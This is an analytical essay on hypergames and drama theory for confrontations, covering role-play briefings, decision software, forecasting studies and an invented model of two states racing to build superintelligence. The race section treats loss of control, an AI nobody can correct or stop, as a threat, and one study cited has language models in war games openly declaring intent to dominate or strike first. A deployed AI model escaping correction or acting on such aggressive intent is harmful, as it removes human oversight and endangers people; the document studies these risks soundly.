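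This makes an unsupported bluff less useful, but "deception-proof" is too strong. A party with convincing false evidence still gains by using it, and one that would secretly settle for less has no reason to say so. People might be franker in a confidential interview, but Howard wants all the parties to see the whole analysis, so the facilitator can't include anything in the table that she has promised to keep secret. Her table shows what each side is willing to say and what the others believe. That is all version 2.5 needs, but it isn't a record of what the parties really want.

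An analyst working from public documents can't ask the parties what they believed. Howard admits that this weakened his reconstruction of the Sarajevo crisis, because drama theory depends on what the parties believed at the time, and he found little in published sources about confrontations on the ground. Kato had the same difficulty with the companies in the DVD dispute. Public statements are good evidence of positions and threats, since parties make them to be heard, but they are poor evidence of how parties privately rank the outcomes, which is another reason to prefer version 2.5 when working from public documents.

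### Role-play from the table

A client can rehearse a plan through role-play before acting on it. Howard thinks most role-play goes badly because the players don't know what their characters are trying to achieve, or what those characters think the others are trying to achieve. His "immersive briefing" supplies both. Each character, played by one person or a team of up to about five, gets a separate account of its history, values, current aims and relationships. The briefing then lists the options, positions, fallbacks and threatened future in each confrontation the character faces. One character's briefing may contradict another's, so the players can begin in a hypergame.

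The players have no script, rules or points to win, and they can change anything in the table if they can convince the others. Howard finds that some players are too faithful to their briefings, especially when they re-enact real events, so he changes the names. He also suggests running the role-play twice, first with instructions to stick to the briefing and then, after a discussion, with more freedom.

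Players may conclude that the militia has no choice but to comply, but this is weak evidence about the real militia, which has a much stronger motive than the players to find another way out. Howard therefore wants the group to challenge any such prediction before relying on it. The role-play is more useful for exposing doubtful assumptions, because whoever plays the militia will notice if the briefing gives it no reason to behave in the way shown in the table.

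Civilians have also used the method. *Immersive drama* (Bryant and Darwin, 2003) describes a workshop in which health service managers tested whether their organisations would notice and correct emerging clinical and management problems. *Exploring inter-organisational relationships in the health service* (Bryant and Darwin, 2004) describes another workshop, in which managers explored how national reforms would change relations between their organisations. Bryant and Darwin used drama theory throughout its design.

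### Tables at every level of command

Howard wants analysts on a commander's staff to link tables at four levels: politicians, senior military staff at home, the commander in the theatre, and units on the ground. Each level can influence those above and below it. A government can change its general's preferences by giving him new orders, and pressure on militiamen at a roadblock can change what their leaders want.

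In the roadblock example, the UN commander has his local commanders press for the removal of each roadblock. He uses local television to tell the militiamen what their leaders have agreed to, and tells the leaders that he is helping them enforce their own policy. The leaders have been quietly keeping the roadblocks in place, and he hopes success on the ground will make them stop. The tables also help him avoid promising too much. The local commanders can all threaten the same air strikes at once, but if they all promise aid, there has to be enough for everyone who complies.

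Crannell, Howard and colleagues (2004), in *How to assess an exit strategy*, turn this into a proposal for a computer-based staff system. Each commander works with a simple table. The staff add detail to it to work out tasks for subordinates, who send back edited tables showing what they have encountered on the ground. Commanders at the same level share tables to settle conflicts between their plans. Crannell and colleagues estimate that assisting staff need two days' training and those who run the analysis need seven. They had watched two NATO exercises and operations in Bosnia, but the commanders there were using informal arrangements, so those observations support the need for coordination more than they support this system.

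General Sir Rupert Smith, who commanded UN forces in Bosnia in 1995, is the best-known soldier to take up Howard's ideas. In his book *The Utility of Force*, Smith writes that Howard's 1998 seminar and their later discussions helped him put his thoughts in order and, for the first time, understand his experiences within a theoretical model. He came to distinguish confrontations, in which each side tries to change the other's intentions, from conflicts, in which they fight.

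Smith applies the distinction to the 1991 Iraq war in the Carnegie Council's *General Sir Rupert Smith Interviewed by Jeffrey McCausland* (2007). After Iraq seized Kuwait, the allied deployment to Saudi Arabia was a confrontation with military support. Smith considers it a success, assuming that Saddam Hussein had meant to keep advancing. His testimony is good evidence that an experienced commander found the theory illuminating. But he learned of the theory after his commands in the Gulf and Bosnia, so his testimony can't show that it would have helped him there.

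### Live hypergames and the software

Bennett and colleagues returned to their shipping study after two years and compared their analysis with what had happened since. They concluded that it had helped build an understanding of the crisis. This is their assessment of their own work, and it is a more modest claim than saying the analysis changed what their client did.

*Floating ideas* (Huxham and Bennett, 1985) describes a later experiment on one person's own decision. The experiment combined hypergames and the analysis of options with cognitive maps, which are diagrams of how someone thinks one thing leads to another. The maps recorded the arguments behind the entries in the tables, and the exercise exposed some deficiencies in the tables. Huxham and Bennett warn that it is difficult to generalise from this case, but tables commonly leave out the reasons for their entries, so six months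 after a session nobody can tell from a tick why the group put it there.

Bennett and Tait's program INTERACT lets users attach notes to each party, option and future. They demonstrate it using newspaper reports of the dispute between Russia and Ukraine over the Black Sea Fleet after the Soviet Union broke up. Starting from deadlock, the program finds that the forces serving in Ukraine could gain by making clear that they might disobey Moscow. Russia could respond by ordering the fleet to sail, but this would provoke a mutiny that Russia doesn't want either. The program therefore marks the response as an "unwilling" sanction.

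All sides would prefer a compromise, but once they reached one, Russia could gain by breaking it and trying to move the fleet. The forces could respond by disobeying, perhaps against their own wishes. Bennett and Tait then add the joint high command of the former Soviet republics to the table, since it might refuse to issue the orders.

The INTERACT program lists the feasible futures, warns when one breaks a rule the user has entered, finds improvements and sanctions, and draws them as a map. It can produce a rough ranking by counting the desirable and undesirable options in each future, but the count gives a nuisance and a disaster equal weight, so the user has to correct the ranking by hand. People still have to supply the parties and options, and the program needs an operator who knows the method. Bennett and Tait recommend keeping a flipchart as well, because the old sheets show how the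 group's thinking developed.

A prototype for several users gave each person control of one party's options and let them negotiate by e-mail. Dilemma Explorer, a newer program, supports version 2.5. Trencsenyi has written a formal language for hypergames so that analysts don't have to draw every table by hand. But Trencsenyi and colleagues found that 9 of the 15 practical studies in their survey used simplified hypergame concepts instead of a complete framework.

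### Language models as drafters and players

Researchers have begun to give some of this work to language models. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (2025) uses them to turn a written description into a game tree, which shows who moves when and what each player knows at that point. It also describes an earlier system that had a model add choices the characters in a story could have made, then computed an equilibrium. Proposing missing choices would be just as useful for an options table, provided people who know the dispute check whether anyone could really make them.

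*Machine learning processes relevant to the development of a Problem Structuring Platform* (Yearworth, 2025) suggests using software to sort large document collections by topic and prepare a first map of causes. Language models would supply general knowledge about the problem. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (Pei et al., 2026) looks to generative AI because combining many people's perspectives in one model takes a lot of manual work.

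Faster drafting doesn't guarantee a better understanding of the problem. *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (2025) reports an experiment with 280 participants that compared three ways of using a language model to find new perspectives on a design problem. None improved the quality of the results, and the models widened the gap between experienced and inexperienced designers. Newer models may do better, but a beginner still has to recognise when a model has produced a bad table.

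In *AI on the Frontline* (2025), the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT) scored six AI models on their advice about real conflicts. They averaged 27 out of 100, and the best scored 37.8. A month later, IFIT's *Improving AI Conflict Resolution Capacities* (2025) reported that simple changes to the instructions reduced the main weaknesses. An analyst who wants a model to draft a table should therefore give it the definitions from one version of the dilemmas, since the versions are easy to mix up.

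Language models can also play the roles of the parties. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Sonnet and Gemini played a game in which they could keep the peace or go to war. Letting them send messages reduced the share of games that ended in conflict to 42.5 percent. Having more than two players raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points, and every game with a known last round ended in conflict. The messages included proposals for informal rules and appeals to past cooperation, but also some open declarations of intent to dominate or strike first.

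Standard theory predicts the last-round result, because players who expect betrayal at the end have less reason to cooperate earlier. The models may have learned that reasoning from textbooks, so the result is weak evidence of how a government would behave. The models are better suited to testing a briefing. An analyst can run the same role-play with them a hundred times, change one assumption and see whether the arguments change, before asking busy people to spend a day on it.

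### Whose side the analyst is on

Howard accepts that private advice will seem right only to people who approve of the client's aims. He thinks Western peacekeepers generally meet this condition, but the method includes no check for it. A militia could use the same table to find out which of the UN's threats were empty.

The proposal by Crannell and colleagues shows how easily the roles become confused. They want the military and civilian aid agencies to plan together using only information they all share, with military staff as facilitators. But the commander also keeps a confidential plan for getting the agencies to take part, including the "carrots and sticks" he can use on them. The aim may be harmless, since joint planning could benefit everyone, but an aid worker who learned of the confidential plan would have good reason to doubt that the facilitators were neutral.

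Howard's defence is that everybody pursues private strategies anyway, and that people who understand their dilemmas learn to argue from common interests. This is persuasive when the parties need each other's cooperation, but weaker when one side can overpower the other.

Deception is easier to detect than unjust coercion. To check a plan for deception, the client can ask whether it would still work if the other side saw the table. The colonel's plan to have his orders confirmed in public would still work, but the Allies' purchase of maps of Calais would have been useless if the Germans had known why they bought them. Deception may be justified in war or against someone breaking into a computer network, but a client should at least know when a plan depends on it. A credible threat would still work if the other side saw the table, however unjust the demand behind it, so the client also has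 to defend the demand itself.

Neutral facilitators have to be paid, and Howard thinks the parties are right to suspect whoever pays them. He proposes funding them through an organisation to which all the parties belong, with the money kept separate from the people who make its policy. Two departments of one company can arrange that fairly easily, but the colonel and the militia probably can't. The analyst who has been advising the colonel should not act as facilitator, because that analyst already knows what the colonel would settle for.

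## Evidence on whether the methods help

In 1999 the New Zealand government split its electricity generator into three companies. Contact Energy, a private rival, wanted to know how they would compete, so its executives played the managers of those companies in a series of trading simulations. The results clashed with the executives' beliefs about the market. They were a good forecast, but they didn't help Contact because the executives ignored them. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, quotes a manager who later said the exercise had foretold the future, as the company found out "to our cost".

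A structuring tool helps if the people who use it see options they had missed, understand their opponents better or decide differently, whereas a predictive model should be right more often than the alternatives. An evaluator can check for these effects by counting the options a group considers, comparing the group's picture of an opponent's ranking with the opponent's own, and asking the group before the analysis starts to write down what it intends to do, so that this can be compared with its later decision. A changed decision may still be a bad one, so someone independent has to judge its quality too.

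Howard makes the boldest claims. In his 1999 book, he promises "striking improvements" for forces that treat confrontations as confrontations, and says the method handles emotion and irrationality "systematically and scientifically". But he also says commanders in Bosnia were already winning confrontations without it, so a general who does well with an options table might have done just as well without one.

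Crannell and colleagues want to judge a peace operation by whether it has changed the intentions of the parties that had been refusing to comply. They argue that counts of incidents and deaths cannot show whether violence will return once the troops leave. This is a sensible measure of the operation, but it doesn't separate the effect of the analysis from the effects of the troops and the aid. Crannell and colleagues apply their measures only to a fictitious example based on NATO exercises.

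### Disputes that were already over

Most of the literature consists of retrospective case studies, such as those of the fall of France, the Sarajevo crisis and the DVD dispute. They show that the tables can represent a complicated dispute, and they sometimes suggest an explanation that historians can check. They are weak evidence that the explanation is right, because the analyst knew the ending while choosing the parties, options and rankings. If the first version gives the wrong result, the analyst can add options or layers of belief until it gives the right one. Bennett (2004), in *Confrontation Analysis: Prediction, Interpretation or Diagnosis?*, warns that a theory with no predictive power may provide only "post hoc comfort".

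An analyst can use the program Trencsenyi published in December 2025 to count the sets of beliefs that would explain an outcome. For the prisoner's dilemma, Trencsenyi gives each player one of four possible attitudes.

| Attitude | Ranking of the four futures, best first |
|---|---|
| **Selfish** | Defect alone, both cooperate, both defect, cooperate alone |
| **Altruistic** | Cooperate alone, both cooperate, both defect, defect alone |
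| **Hostile** | Defect alone, both defect, both cooperate, cooperate alone |
| **Cooperative** | Both cooperate, defect alone, both defect, cooperate alone |

Each player also has a belief about the other's attitude. That makes 4 × 4 = 16 perceived games for each player, and 16² = 256 level 2 hypergames. The program found that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in four of the perceived games, those in which the player is altruistic or cooperative and believes the other is too. Each player could perceive any of these four games, so 4² = 16 hypergames explain why both players cooperated. If each player assumes that the other shares his attitude, four hypergames remain, all at level 1.

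Trencsenyi tested only mutual cooperation, but the same rules give results for the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Perceived games that fit, for each player | Level 2 hypergames that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 × 2 = 4 | 16 |
| Both defect | 3 × 3 = 9 | 81 |
| Only the first player defects | 2 × 1 = 2 | 4 |
| Only the second player defects | 1 × 2 = 2 | 4 |

Anything the players do is rational under some set of beliefs. The four attitudes already exclude most possibilities. If all 24 strict rankings of the four futures were allowed, 20,736 hypergames would explain mutual cooperation. Finding a hypergame that fits is therefore no achievement without separate evidence, such as letters or earlier behaviour.

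For the fall of France, the program found only one explanation: the Germans expected the French to move north and did not think they had any other option. This agrees with what Bennett and Dando proposed in 1979. But the result depended on Trencsenyi's having fixed the French game and all the rankings beforehand, and relaxing one further assumption produces a rival explanation. If the Germans had ruled out attacking in the north, the Ardennes would also have been their best choice against a France they expected to reinforce the Maginot line (3 against 1). The program is more useful for finding such rival explanations than for confirming a preferred one, since an analyst can then look for documents that would rule some of them out.

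### What 49 applications show

The review by Trencsenyi and colleagues is limited as broader evidence because it leaves out most of the work on helping people think. They began with 380 search results and removed duplicates, papers in other languages, surveys, and 202 papers that did not really apply hypergames. Of the 123 left, they excluded 74 in which the hypergame served only an analyst and did not affect how any agent in the model behaved. The remaining 49 are mostly about software and robots.

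More than half of the 49 papers concern cybersecurity, where a typical problem is placing decoys to mislead an intruder. Most of the others deal with game theory or robotics, and three simulate social reasoning. Nearly half of the 49 are purely theoretical. The text of the review gives 12 experimental and 15 practical papers, but its tables list 15 experimental and 12 practical. "Practical" means that the system could be deployed and its developers tested it in a realistic simulation. The review doesn't report how many systems have entered service.

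Thirty-five papers use a complete hypergame model, but most of the practical ones simplify the theory. This suggests that the useful part may be the basic idea of giving each party its own game, and that designers can often do without the full hierarchy of beliefs. However, the evidence comes from a small community, and two pairs of authors wrote nearly a third of the papers.

When a simulated defender using hypergames beats a simulated attacker, that is evidence that hypergames can improve automated decisions, as long as real attackers misread the situation in the way the designers assumed. It is very little evidence that hypergames help people analyse a conflict themselves. A colonel doing so has to notice that the militia may not know about his tanks, whereas the designers of a simulation decide in advance what the attacker doesn't know.

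### An analysis written before the war

An analyst can guard against hindsight bias by writing the analysis down before anyone knows the outcome. Drama theorists have applied their method to long-running disputes such as the Iranian nuclear talks and climate policy, but even an analysis of an ongoing dispute tests the method only if it rules out some possible outcomes.

In late January 2003, the United States and Britain were seeking a UN resolution authorising force against Iraq. Over a few days, using only media reports, Bennett built a table with three parties: Saddam Hussein, the United States with Britain, and the countries that were wavering at the UN. Saddam could comply fully, defy the demands or do just "enough". The Americans and British could attack, and the waverers could support them. Bennett later published his notes unchanged.

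The table drew Bennett's attention to a contradiction. Washington and London demanded that Saddam disarm, but they also spoke of removing him. If he expected an attack whatever he did, he had no reason to disarm first. If the United States sincerely wanted disarmament, it had a cooperation dilemma, because it had to convince Saddam that complying would save him. Bennett saw remarkably little effort to do so. He concluded that the two governments were trapped by their own rhetoric, or weren't much worried about the dilemma, or both. He also suggested that Saddam's partial compliance might be meant to split the waverers from the Americans.

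More than a year later, Bennett found nothing in his notes that looked embarrassingly wrong. But the notes would have been hard to prove wrong, because they left open four explanations of Saddam's behaviour and did not forecast whether there would be a resolution or a war. Bennett came closest to a forecast when he wrote that self-interest would "probably" lead the waverers to support the American position, or at least not veto it, but he followed this with reasons they might refuse. In March the United States and Britain gave up on the resolution and invaded without it. Bennett concedes that the analysis was too cautious, that it should have given more weight to the possibility that Iraq had no banned weapons, and that he can't easily judge what he would have seen without the model.

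His own paper gives a good example of unaided prediction. After American forces diverted an airliner carrying men accused of hijacking the cruise ship *Achille Lauro*, the political scientist Philip Schrodt immediately wrote down that Egypt would protest but do little else, because it depended on American aid, and that Italy would not extradite the hijackers. Most of his predictions came true. He considered the analysis ordinary, but knew of no formal model that could come close to it. Bennett's experiment lacked a comparison of this kind, which someone could have provided by writing a second set of notes from the same newspapers without a table.

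Bennett argues that it is more reasonable to expect these theories to predict behaviour than outcomes. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and whoever swerves loses. An observer who knows the game can't tell from that who will swerve, but has reason to expect each driver to try to look committed, perhaps by throwing away the steering wheel. An analyst can test predictions about tactics by specifying which tactic should follow from which dilemma, then checking whether people without that dilemma use it less often. Bennett and McQuade used role-plays in the 1990s to test hypotheses from drama theory, which is a better approach than looking for dilemmas in old newspapers.

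### Tests against real decisions

Green ran a much larger forecasting test. He gave people short descriptions of six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a disagreement between American football players and team owners, and asked them to choose the most likely decision from a list. Some used their own judgement, and others acted out the conflict in groups until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Green also invited 558 game theorists to make forecasts using their expertise, and 21 did. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) extended the comparison to eight conflicts, five of them from earlier research.

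| Method | Correct in 2002 | Correct in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 28% of 207 forecasts | 32% of 357 |
| Game theorists | 37% of 99 | 31% of 102 |
| Role-play | 64% of 158 | 62% of 105 |

Guessing at random would have been right 27 percent of the time in the 2002 study. The game theorists' lead of nine percentage points over unaided judgement could be due to chance, since a rough calculation that treats every forecast as independent puts the 95 percent margin of error at about 11 points.

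The game theorists' lead also came almost entirely from one conflict. *Role Play Works* reports that in the five conflicts where the parties interacted, game theorists were right 28 percent of the time and students using their own judgement 27 percent. To average 37 percent overall, the game theorists must have been right about 80 percent of the time on the sixth. That conflict concerned a drug company's board, with its customers absent, so the game theorists did best where there was the least interaction to analyse. *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, a commentary on the first study, adds that some biases in the design favoured game theory.

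These results count against using ordinary game theory to forecast such disputes, but they don't show whether hypergames or drama theory would do better. Green mentions both as more realistic extensions that might predict more accurately, but he tested neither separately. He also says he did not study whether the methods help people generate strategic ideas. His format would have made that difficult, because everyone chose from a fixed list of decisions and could not have got credit for thinking of a new threat, as General Rose did in Sarajevo.

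Role-play did much better, although most of the players were students with no special knowledge of the disputes. In the nurses' dispute, 18 of 22 groups reached the same agreement as the real parties. This supports Howard's advice to rehearse a confrontation, and suggests that role-play predicts outcomes better than its artificial setting might lead one to expect. But across all the disputes, more than a third of the role-plays ended differently from the real conflict, so a client shouldn't rely on a single run. The players had no options tables or lists of dilemmas, so the results don't show whether Howard's briefings improve on a plain description of the conflict.

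The premise behind hypergames has better experimental support than the procedure. Green describes a study by Babcock and colleagues in which everyone read the same account of a legal dispute and estimated a fair judgement. Half had learned beforehand that they would represent the complainant, and the other half the defendant. The two groups gave different estimates and interpreted the material in ways that suited their own side. People in a dispute can evidently see different games even with identical information, but it doesn't follow that drawing up two tables will help them notice.

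Bennett reports that would-be users can usually follow a finished analysis of options table but struggle to make one for a real case. He thinks confrontation analysis is easier, because the parties' public positions and threats give the analyst somewhere to start. That is plausible, but it is hard to find a fair comparison between groups using either kind of table and groups simply talking the problem through.

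### Comparisons that are still possible

When asked for such a comparison, practitioners reasonably reply that every intervention is unique. A client can't face the same crisis twice, once with an analyst and once without, and the result depends on the facilitator, the timing and who is in the room. Asking participants whether a workshop helped doesn't solve this, because a day of uninterrupted discussion might have pleased them just as much.

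Real crises can't be repeated, but role-play can, as Green's 22 runs of the nurses' dispute show. Researchers could randomly assign groups to prepare for the same dispute with either an options table or an ordinary discussion of equal length. Before play began, each side would privately rank the main futures and guess how the other side had ranked them. The researchers could then compare how well the groups guessed and how many options they had thought of. Judges who didn't know how a group had prepared could rate its plan.

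If 30 percent of groups normally produce a good plan and the table raises that to 50 percent, a study would need about 93 groups with each method to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. That is a large study, but Green's first paper drew on 158 role-plays, and the 280-person experiment on language models and design problems shows that researchers can measure this sort of effect.

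Tests that are easier to run could expose other weaknesses. Two analysts could work separately from the same documents to see whether they find the same dilemmas. If they don't, the result depends heavily on the analyst. Researchers could also give some analysts the true ending of an obscure dispute and others a false one. If both groups explained their endings equally easily, a good fit between an analysis and the outcome would be weak evidence for the method.

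Studies of real clients can't have a control group, but clients can write down their options, their view of the opponent and their intended decision before the first session and again after the last. The analyst should also ask what prompted any change, since something other than the sessions may have caused it. For example, if the colonel had planned to send in the tanks but instead asked his superiors to confirm his orders, his answer would show whether he got the idea from the table or from a telephone call that morning.

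The more time and money a method requires, the more evidence clients should demand. An afternoon with a flipchart is a small risk, because a client who learns nothing can go back to ordinary discussion. A computer system with trained staff at every level of command is a much larger commitment, so its buyers should ask for a controlled trial first.

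## A worked example with two states racing to build advanced AI

The closest precedent for a hypergame of an AI race is a model of treaty talks about genetic data. Countries in the Convention on Biological Diversity are negotiating over digital sequence information, the genetic data of plants, animals and microbes held in computer databases. Some want it open to every researcher, while others consider it the property of the country the organism came from. In *More Than Just a Game*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, Bol (2025) models the talks as a hypergame between a provider country, where the organisms live, and a user country, whose companies turn the data into products.

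### Treaty talks over genetic data

Each country can keep its data and discoveries open or put them under national control. Bol takes two attitudes from international relations theory. A liberal state cares about how much it gains and thinks cooperation can last, while a realist state cares about how its gains compare with the other side's and expects others to take advantage of it. Since each side can hold either attitude, there are four base games. In each pair of ranks, the provider's comes first, and 4 is best.

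| | Both liberal | Only the user is realist | Only the provider is realist | Both realist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both open** | 4, 4 | 4, 3 | 2, 4 | 4, 4 |
| **Only the provider open** | 1, 2 | 2, 4 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |
| **Only the user open** | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Both in control** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |

When both states are liberal, the game has two equilibria: both stay open or both take control. If exactly one state is realist, only mutual control is stable, because the realist takes control whatever the other state does and the liberal would rather do the same than be exploited. Bol reports that mutual control is also the only equilibrium between two realists. But with the ranks printed for that game, neither state gains by leaving joint openness, which makes it an equilibrium too, so either the text or the ranks must be wrong.

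Each country may believe it is in any of the four games, which gives 16 combinations, seven of which involve the game with the doubtful ranks. When a country sees two equilibria, it aims for the more rewarding one if it is ambitious and the safer one if it is cautious. If both countries are cautious, all 16 combinations end in mutual control. If both are ambitious, nine end in mutual control, six leave one country exploited, and one ends in joint openness. Mistrust therefore makes national sovereignty the more stable outcome, even when openness would suit both sides better.

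In the summer of 2025, Bol interviewed a representative of a provider country, a representative of a user country, an expert on the subject and a patent negotiator. The user country's representative said, "We would prefer to avoid an arms race". Bol concludes that both sides are probably liberal but each takes the other for a realist. Each then chooses control, as the other expected, so neither learns that it misjudged the other.

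The Cali Fund, which is meant to share the benefits, shows why such a mistake is hard to correct. Companies that use the data should pay 1 percent of their profits or 0.1 percent of their revenue into the fund, but payment is voluntary. The fund opened in February 2025 and was still empty in August, and a provider can't tell whether that reflects bad faith or a slow start.

Matters can get worse if only one side changes its mind. In Bol's model, a surprised country keeps its own attitude and revises its view of the other's. Suppose the provider comes to trust the user and opens its data, while the user is still suspicious and keeps control. The provider then decides the user is a realist, and the user decides the provider is liberal. In the next round they swap roles, and they can keep alternating without ever trusting each other at the same time.

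Bol does not offer this as a prediction. The model has only one provider and one user, leaves out trust built up over many rounds, and uses rankings that no negotiator has checked. Four interviews are also weak evidence for what two large groups of countries believe about each other. The results also depend on what "realist" means. In one variation, two cautious realists who both consider a complete breakdown the worst outcome choose openness. That variation is the most relevant to AI, where some people fear that a race could end in disaster for everyone.

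### An invented race

This example and all its numbers are invented. North and South, the two states from the arms race, must each decide whether to race towards AI far more capable than people or hold back. Each has a belief, *p*, about how likely a race is to end in loss of control, meaning that nobody can correct or stop the AI. Winning is worth 10, losing to the rival −2, mutual restraint 4 and loss of control −20. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so a race that stays under control is worth 4 on average, halfway between 10 and −2.

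| | Value to North | If *p* = 0.1 | If *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Only North races** | 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p* | 7 | 1 |
| **Both race** | 4(1 − *p*) − 20*p* | 1.6 | −3.2 |
| **Only South races** | −2(1 − *p*) − 20*p* | −3.8 | −7.4 |

If South races, North does better by racing too, whatever *p* is (short of certain disaster), because holding back gives up the chance of winning without making South's race any safer. If South holds back, North gains by racing alone only when

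10(1 − *p*) − 20*p* > 4, which means *p* < 0.2.

At *p* = 0.1 the game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. At *p* = 0.3 it becomes a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint is the best outcome for each state, but holding back is the better choice only if the other state does the same. These are the two rankings that made the original arms race and its hypergame look identical to an outside observer.

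A state in a stag hunt doesn't need to be certain of its rival. Let *q* be North's estimate of the chance that South will hold back. North should hold back if

*q* > (1 − *p*) / 4*p*.

The state needs to be about 58 percent sure at *p* = 0.3 but only 25 percent sure at *p* = 0.5, so a state that fears the race more needs less trust in its rival before it will stay out.

### Two states that misread each other

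Suppose both states are at 0.3, but each thinks the other is at 0.1. In North's perceived game, South will race whatever North does. North would then get −3.2 by racing and −7.4 by holding back, so it races. South reasons the same way. Both get −3.2 when they could have had 4. Each sees the other race, as it expected, so like the countries in Bol's thesis, neither has a reason to question its beliefs.

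Suppose North learns the truth, perhaps from a spy. South still thinks North is at 0.1 and still plans to race. If North knows this, it races too, and its better information changes nothing. If North assumes that South has also learned the truth, it may hold back and end up with −7.4. South would then be surprised and might revise its opinion of North, but by that time South could have won the race or lost control of it. A state that loses a race to superintelligence may not get another chance, whereas a country that opens a database too early can close it to new users and try again later.

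So North has to correct both its own belief about South and South's belief about North, and each state has to know that the other's belief has changed. Even then, it is still an equilibrium for both to race, as in the earlier arms race, so they would need a way to stop at the same time, such as an agreed date with inspections.

### Two states that really disagree

Now suppose North is at 0.3, South is at 0.1, and each knows what the other thinks. South races because it would rather win than share restraint, and North races because South does. From outside, this looks just like the race between two frightened states, but the remedy is different. If North assured South that it would hold back, South would only learn that it could race alone and get 7. North has to persuade South that the danger is greater than South thinks, with evidence such as experiments or accidents that South's own scientists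 find convincing.

Persuading South is not enough if the change stays secret. If South moves from 0.1 to 0.3 without North noticing, North still expects South to race and would then need the reassurance that was useless before.

| North's *p* | South's *p* | What each thinks of the other | Result | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Both are right | Both race | The gain from racing alone, or both views of the danger |
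| 0.3 | 0.3 | Each thinks the other is at 0.1 | Both race | Both beliefs about the other |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | North is right; South thinks North is at 0.1 | South races, and so does North if it knows of South's mistake | South's belief about North |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | Both are right | Both race | South's view of the danger |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Both are right and know it | Both race or both hold back | Confidence that the other will hold back |

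When a state is at 0.1, a penalty can also work. South gains 3 by racing alone instead of sharing restraint, so a penalty worth more than 3 would remove the temptation. North's threat to start racing too could serve as that penalty, since a race by both would cut South's payoff from 7 to 1.6. But North would have to detect South's race early enough to catch up.

An analyst advising North should ask its officials in private whether they would stop if they were certain that South would too. An answer of "no" suggests a prisoner's dilemma, and "yes" suggests a stag hunt. The analyst should then ask how the officials think South would answer, and what they base that on.

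### How Washington and Beijing describe the race

In public, the American government has mostly answered no to the first question. Emmie Hine, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*, compares the AI plans that the United States and China published within days of each other in July 2025. The American plan, "Winning the Race", opened with a statement by President Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds much the same attitude in both parties. At a Senate hearing that May, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China.

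Beijing has sounded more cooperative. Its plan called for a global system of AI governance through the United Nations. On a visit to the White House in September 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI should always remain under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump wrote the same day that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took as opposition to new safeguards. Earlier that month, Trump had told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins".

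ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that the summit led the two governments to set up a channel to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to schedule a follow-up for November. The Chinese account of the summit, described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), mentioned working together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. This is weak evidence about *p*, because a government can worry about terrorists using AI and still be confident of controlling its own systems.

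These statements fit several games. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) comes closest to the story of misreading. It argues that China isn't obviously trying, at least in public, to reach superintelligence before the United States, but might feel compelled to try if the idea of a race takes hold. It adds that some Americans who describe a race probably believe in it, while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose. Those who exaggerate on purpose aren't misreading China, so showing them better evidence about it would achieve nothing.

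*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) points instead to real disagreement, warning that states could hold very different expectations of what AI will do and that the uncertainty might clear up only when it is too late. It asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had disagreed widely about how destructive the bombs were. In the invented race, this kind of disagreement corresponds to South being at 0.1 and North at 0.3.

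Others think the rivalry is real whatever either side believes about loss of control. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, though not for other countries. AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that both capitals consider AI critical to their economic and military strength. Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, which is some evidence against the view that nobody in China is racing. But Wu speaks for a company, and the announcement doesn't show what Xi would do if the Americans stopped.

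News coverage supports more than one reading. A week before the summit, ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) said in its headline that each country saw the other as the problem. Four days later, ABC News' *China and the US are competing for AI dominance* (2026) emphasised their shared concerns about safety. Both could be accurate, since two governments at 0.3 might share a fear of AI and still blame each other for the race.

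On this evidence, Washington is easier to place than Beijing. American leaders have repeatedly said in public that they want to win, which suggests that their *p* is below 0.2 or that they value winning very highly. Chinese leaders' statements fit a *p* of 0.3, but a state at 0.1 would have good reason to make the same statements, because either would benefit if its rival held back. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque, so scholars have to infer its intentions from public messages and rule changes.

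If Washington's figure really is below 0.2, the argument over whether China is racing matters less than it seems, because proof that Beijing would hold back becomes useful only once American leaders are frightened enough to prefer mutual restraint to winning the race.

### What would make a moratorium stable

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two self-interested states would pause the development of superintelligence. They fix the chance of catastrophe at 15 percent if a state races and wins, based on surveys of AI researchers, and vary the harm a catastrophe would do, *C*. A safe win is worth 1, and *W* measures how much better it is to win than to lose. Two of the seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2025 for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

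The model has four "worlds".

| World | What the states do |
|---|---|
| **Preemption** | Both race |
| **Trust** | Each pauses if it expects the other to |
| **Safe Harmony** | Both pause |
| **Subversion** | The leader pauses and the laggard races |

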